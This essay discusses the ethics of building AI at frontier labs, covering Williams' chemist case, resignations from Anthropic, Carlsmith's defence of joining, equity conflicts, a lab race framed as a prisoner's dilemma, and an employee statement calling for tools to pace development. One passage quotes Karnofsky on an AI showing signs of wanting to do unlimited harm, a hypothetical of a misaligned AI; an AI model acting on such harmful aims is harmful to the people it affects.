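Most moral traditions are stricter about an engineer who trains a dangerous AI system than about a citizen who does nothing about AI, because the engineer helps to create the danger while the citizen only fails to help. The demandingness objection is also weaker when applied to the engineer's case, because someone who refuses to build superintelligence gives up one job and can still do almost anything else with her life.

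Many who stay reply that the work will go on without them in worse hands. The British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed a case like this in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work to support his family, is offered a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. He hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. A simple count of consequences favours accepting. Williams thought this left out George's own connection to what he does, as if it made no difference who made the weapons.

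When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he rejected the argument that AI would otherwise be built by worse hands. He thought people there understood the risks but had convinced themselves that no rival would act responsibly. According to Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called joining the race an arrogant gamble that a private company should not take, and said it would require extraordinary confidence that no better path existed. He thought there was a better path, because incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement between American companies more feasible. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports that he also said excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China could be used to justify pressing ahead. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, had left in February 2026. According to Notebookcheck,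 he wrote that economic pressure had led to decisions he could not reconcile with his values.

Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* reports that Coxon accepted his resignation would not slow the race by itself. A company can usually hire someone else, so much of the effect of leaving comes from what the person says when they go. The effect also depends on the kind of work they did. Coxon's research made models more capable, while Hubinger works on making them safe, so the danger might grow if a less careful person replaced Hubinger.

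Stanciuc reports that Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks was less reassuring in Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and that more senior employees are more worried. The companies can't all be right that their competitors are less responsible.

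Joe Carlsmith, whose step-by-step estimate of the risk came out above 10%, gave the fullest defence of joining an AI company in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to build superintelligence yet. He took a job shaping the character of Anthropic's AI because he thought he could do it well and because AI companies can do some useful things that outsiders can't, such as sharing credible evidence of danger. He thinks the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, but he isn't sure, and he argues that his work there could do good even if he is wrong.

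Carlsmith acknowledges that he might make the company look more trustworthy than it is, and that colleagues and money might change his views. A reader asked why he would accept shares, since he could lose a fortune by concluding that a system was unsafe. An employee with shares replied that money hardly affected his decisions, and another reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Carlsmith kept the shares for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his own security and family, and promised to reconsider. Even Coxon, who left before his Anthropic shares vested, still holds shares in OpenAI.

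Workers can also stay and demand change together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that see a need to slow down but can't risk doing so alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. A binding agreement can solve this in a way that one resignation can't. Willison (2026) reports that in July 2026, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development."

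Signing required little sacrifice, and the statement asked for the means to slow down, not for a slowdown. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that one signatory, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. But Nolan notes that OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August. Employees who stay could press their companies harder by saying publicly what they would refuse to work on.

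They also need to know when they would leave. Carlsmith says he would go if he could no longer write freely or decided that joining had been a mistake. In an interview quoted by a reader of Carlsmith's post, Karnofsky said he would want no part in developing an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his choice would depend on what a pause could achieve. Signs are usually unclear, and someone with shares and friends at the company may find a reason to wait each time. She would find it harder to keep making excuses if she wrote down her conditions for leaving before she started and gave a copy to a friend outside the company.
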